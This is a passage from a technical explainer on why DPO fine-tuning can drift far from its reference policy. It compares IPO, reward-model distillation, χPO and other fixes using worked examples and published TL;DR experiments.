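where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Making B 22,000 times less likely relative to A takes t = 136 when β = 0.1 and t = 11,018 when β = 1. Progress also slows down. Once the margin is large, training ten times as long adds only 2.3 to Δ_π, although with β = 0.1 that is still 23 nats of log-odds.

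The KL divergence can be finite even when the margin is infinite. A policy that always gives response y has a divergence of −log π_ref(y), which is 0.69 nats if the reference policy gives y half the time. If y is a summary with a reference probability of e⁻⁶⁰, the divergence is 60 nats. Collapsing onto a single long response therefore produces a much larger divergence than two-response examples suggest.

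### Early stopping and noisy labels

Most developers stop training long before DPO reaches its limit, and this protects them as much as β does. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, varied β and the number of passes through the TL;DR data, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as judge. A larger β slowed the decline in win rate but did not prevent it. With β = 0.05, DPO's win rate was 55.8% after one pass, 50.3% after two and 38.0% after four. With β = 0.005, it was 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four.

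Disagreement among labellers also helps limit the divergence, because it gives the loss a finite optimum. If response A beats response B in eight comparisons out of ten, the best implicit margin is log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, reaching that margin still changes the log-odds by 13.9 nats. In a neural network, conflicting labels on similar pairs can have the same effect, since the model can't easily fit each pair separately. Developers can also treat each recorded winner as having won with a probability of 90%, which limits the best margin to 2.2.

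Reward models can have the same problem in principle, because developers fit them with the same logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it because developers regularise reward models and don't fit them perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it can't benefit from this underfitting.

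### Giving the margin a finite target

IPO keeps margins from growing without limit because its squared loss has a fixed target. It trains the winner's log-ratio to exceed the loser's by exactly 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β, so the gradient reduces the margin of any pair that has passed this target. Suppose the reference policy is uniform over two responses, A and B, and A always wins. IPO then gives A a probability of 62% when τ = 1 and 99.3% when τ = 0.1, whereas DPO moves towards 100% in both cases.

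Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the pattern by training policies that choose among three responses for 18,000 steps. Their dataset compared each pair of responses once, and the labels ranked the responses consistently. DPO converged to always choosing the top response at every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when τ was large. These experiments involved no language models, so the later TL;DR runs by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, in which IPO over-optimised less than DPO, are better evidence that the change from DPO to IPO matters in practice.

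IPO aims for the same gap on every pair, however close the two responses were, whereas reward-model distillation gives each pair its own target. Fisch and colleagues first fit an explicit reward model to the preferences, then train the policy so that its implicit margin matches the reward margin, using the squared loss from the comparison of pair weights. Every target margin is finite because the reward model outputs finite numbers. The pairs used for distillation need no human labels, so developers can add any number of them to improve coverage, and they can compute all the rewards before training the policy.

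If the pairs cover every possible response, the policy that minimises this loss is the target policy for the chosen reward model. If they cover fewer, response C from the opening example remains unconstrained, because the loss still depends only on ratios within pairs. A second version therefore adds a penalty on KL(π_ref || π), the divergence in the opposite direction to the one in J. Developers can estimate this penalty from reference responses, without sampling from the trained model. In the opening example, it is 0.18 nats at the target policy and 2.3 nats for the policy that mostly produces C.

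The reversed divergence is much less sensitive to small amounts of output that the reference model rarely produces. Moving 10% of the probability to new responses, and scaling down all the others equally, gives a reversed divergence of about 0.11 nats, however unlikely the new responses were under the reference model. If their reference probability was one in a million, the divergence that HyPO penalises would be about 1.1 nats, and it grows as that probability falls.

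Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR datasets, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of pairs. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and significantly better on biased data. They judged the methods by reward, so the results suggest that distillation protects against misleading preferences but don't show how well it controls KL divergence.

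### When the preferred response also loses probability

DPO can make the preferred response less likely even as its loss falls, because the loss only requires the rejected response's log-probability to fall further. This effect, called likelihood displacement, matters for KL divergence because the lost probability has to go to responses outside the pair, and the pair contains no information about them.

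Fisch and colleagues explain one cause with a bag-of-words model, which chooses each word independently and ignores order. Take a vocabulary of three words, "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and one pair in which "good film" beat "bad film". The word "film" appears in both responses, so its effect cancels and training only raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad". After each has moved by 3, the probabilities, calculated from their model, are:

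| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| good film (preferred) | 11.1% | 4.5% |
| bad film (rejected) | 11.1% | 0.01% |
| good good (not in the data) | 11.1% | 90.3% |

With β = 0.1, the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.44, so training is going well by that measure. The preferred response gains probability at first and loses it only once "good" starts taking probability from "film". Fisch and colleagues find that the decline is faster when the two responses are similar, which makes it hard to choose a single stopping time. A real language model uses context and could learn to stop after one "good", so the example shows the mechanism but not how often it does harm.

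Displacement can also be correct. Suppose three responses have rewards 1, 2 and 3, the reference policy is uniform and β = 1. The target policy gives them probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, so the middle response falls from 33% to 24% even though it is better than the worst one. A model trained only on comparisons of the two worse responses would be right to lower the probability of both if it had correctly inferred what makes the third one better. Song and colleagues prove that this can happen when rewards depend linearly on known features of the responses and the data cover those features well.

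The outcome depends on whether the model extrapolates correctly, and Huang and colleagues construct a case where it doesn't. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%, and a poor response has a reward of 0 and a probability of 49%. Two rare responses have a probability of 0.5% each. One has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner only has to infer which is which from the data. But a dataset of 100 pairs has a 13% chance of containing neither rare response, in which case the learner has no basis for preferring one over the other and may pick the wrong one.

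If it does, DPO with β = 0.1 lowers the probability of both responses in the data, the safe one from 50% to 40% and the poor one from 49% to 0.3%. The probability of the worthless rare response, which nobody evaluated, rises to 60%, and the expected reward falls from 0.255 to 0.201.

### A penalty that grows faster than KL

Huang and colleagues blame this failure on the KL divergence itself, which they consider too weak a penalty for rare responses. They add the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

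$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

If a response's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, it contributes 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 50 to the χ² divergence. A statistical reason to prefer the χ² divergence is that it limits how wrong the learned reward can be, on average, on the new policy's responses. If a reward model has an average squared error of ε² on the reference policy's responses, its average absolute error on another policy's responses is at most ε√(1 + 2χ²).

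The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Writing z for π/π_ref, it replaces β log z in the loss with β(z + log z). Under DPO's target policy, z can grow exponentially with 1/β, but under χPO's it grows only about linearly. The table shows what both methods do in the example with two rare responses when the learner has picked the wrong one. The figures follow from the formulas for the two optimal policies:

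| β | DPO, safe response | DPO, reward | χPO, safe response | χPO, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.002 | 94.9% | 0.474 |
| 0.1 | 40.1% | 0.201 | 93.4% | 0.467 |
| 0.2 | 83.1% | 0.416 | 78.2% | 0.393 |
| 1 | 61.8% | 0.313 | 56.1% | 0.285 |

DPO regularizes too little when β is small and too much when β is large. At β = 1, it still produces the poor response more than a third of the time. It does well only in a narrow range between these extremes, and at β = 0.2 it outperforms χPO. With larger datasets, though, χPO can use a small β safely, and its reward approaches the safe response's reward of 0.5 much faster than DPO's does with any β. At β = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.7 nats for DPO and 0.5 for χPO.

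Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. χPO is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy. The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a model that can represent the optimal policy, and a limit on the implicit margins between all responses, including those outside the data. The guarantee depends partly on that last assumption, because a loss on pairs of A and B still can't determine the probability of C.

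In their TL;DR experiment, χPO and DPO performed about equally at the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. χPO held up better in the settings where DPO did very badly. Its win rate was still 48.0% after four passes, and with β = 0.005 it stayed between 50.6% and 52.8%. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence at the same β, partly because it adds a second penalty with the same coefficient. Its practical advantage is that a poor choice of β or training length does less damage.

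A simpler repair adds an ordinary fine-tuning term to DPO to keep reference responses likely. Apart from a constant, this term is the reversed KL penalty that Fisch and colleagues use. Huang and colleagues show that this repair also fails in a version of their example, and that its existing guarantees need a convexity condition that language models don't meet. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, which has a guarantee like χPO's and doesn't require knowing how the responses in the dataset were produced. The proof covers only the tabular setting, where each response has its own parameter.

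### Is β still a useful control?

β is still useful. In the film-review experiment, offline DPO got more reward than PPO at every KL divergence. Raising β also slowed the decline in the runs by Huang and colleagues. When the dataset covers the relevant responses and training lasts about one pass, β is a convenient setting that requires no sampling, and setting it too high wastes useful preference data.

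Offline DPO does not always generalise badly, either. Rafailov and colleagues thought their early results showed that DPO handled unfamiliar prompts about as well as PPO, though they called for a more comprehensive study. DPO's summaries of news articles had a higher win rate than PPO's. However, these results concern unfamiliar prompts, while the coverage results concern unfamiliar responses.

β can't fix the KL divergence at a chosen value. With the same β, the divergence depends on the length of training, the coverage of the data and, as the over-optimisation runs showed, the size of the model. To check the divergence against a particular limit, a developer can sample responses from each saved checkpoint and average log(π/π_ref) over them. This estimates the KL divergence without labels or a reward model, and it can reveal drift that doesn't show up in the training loss.
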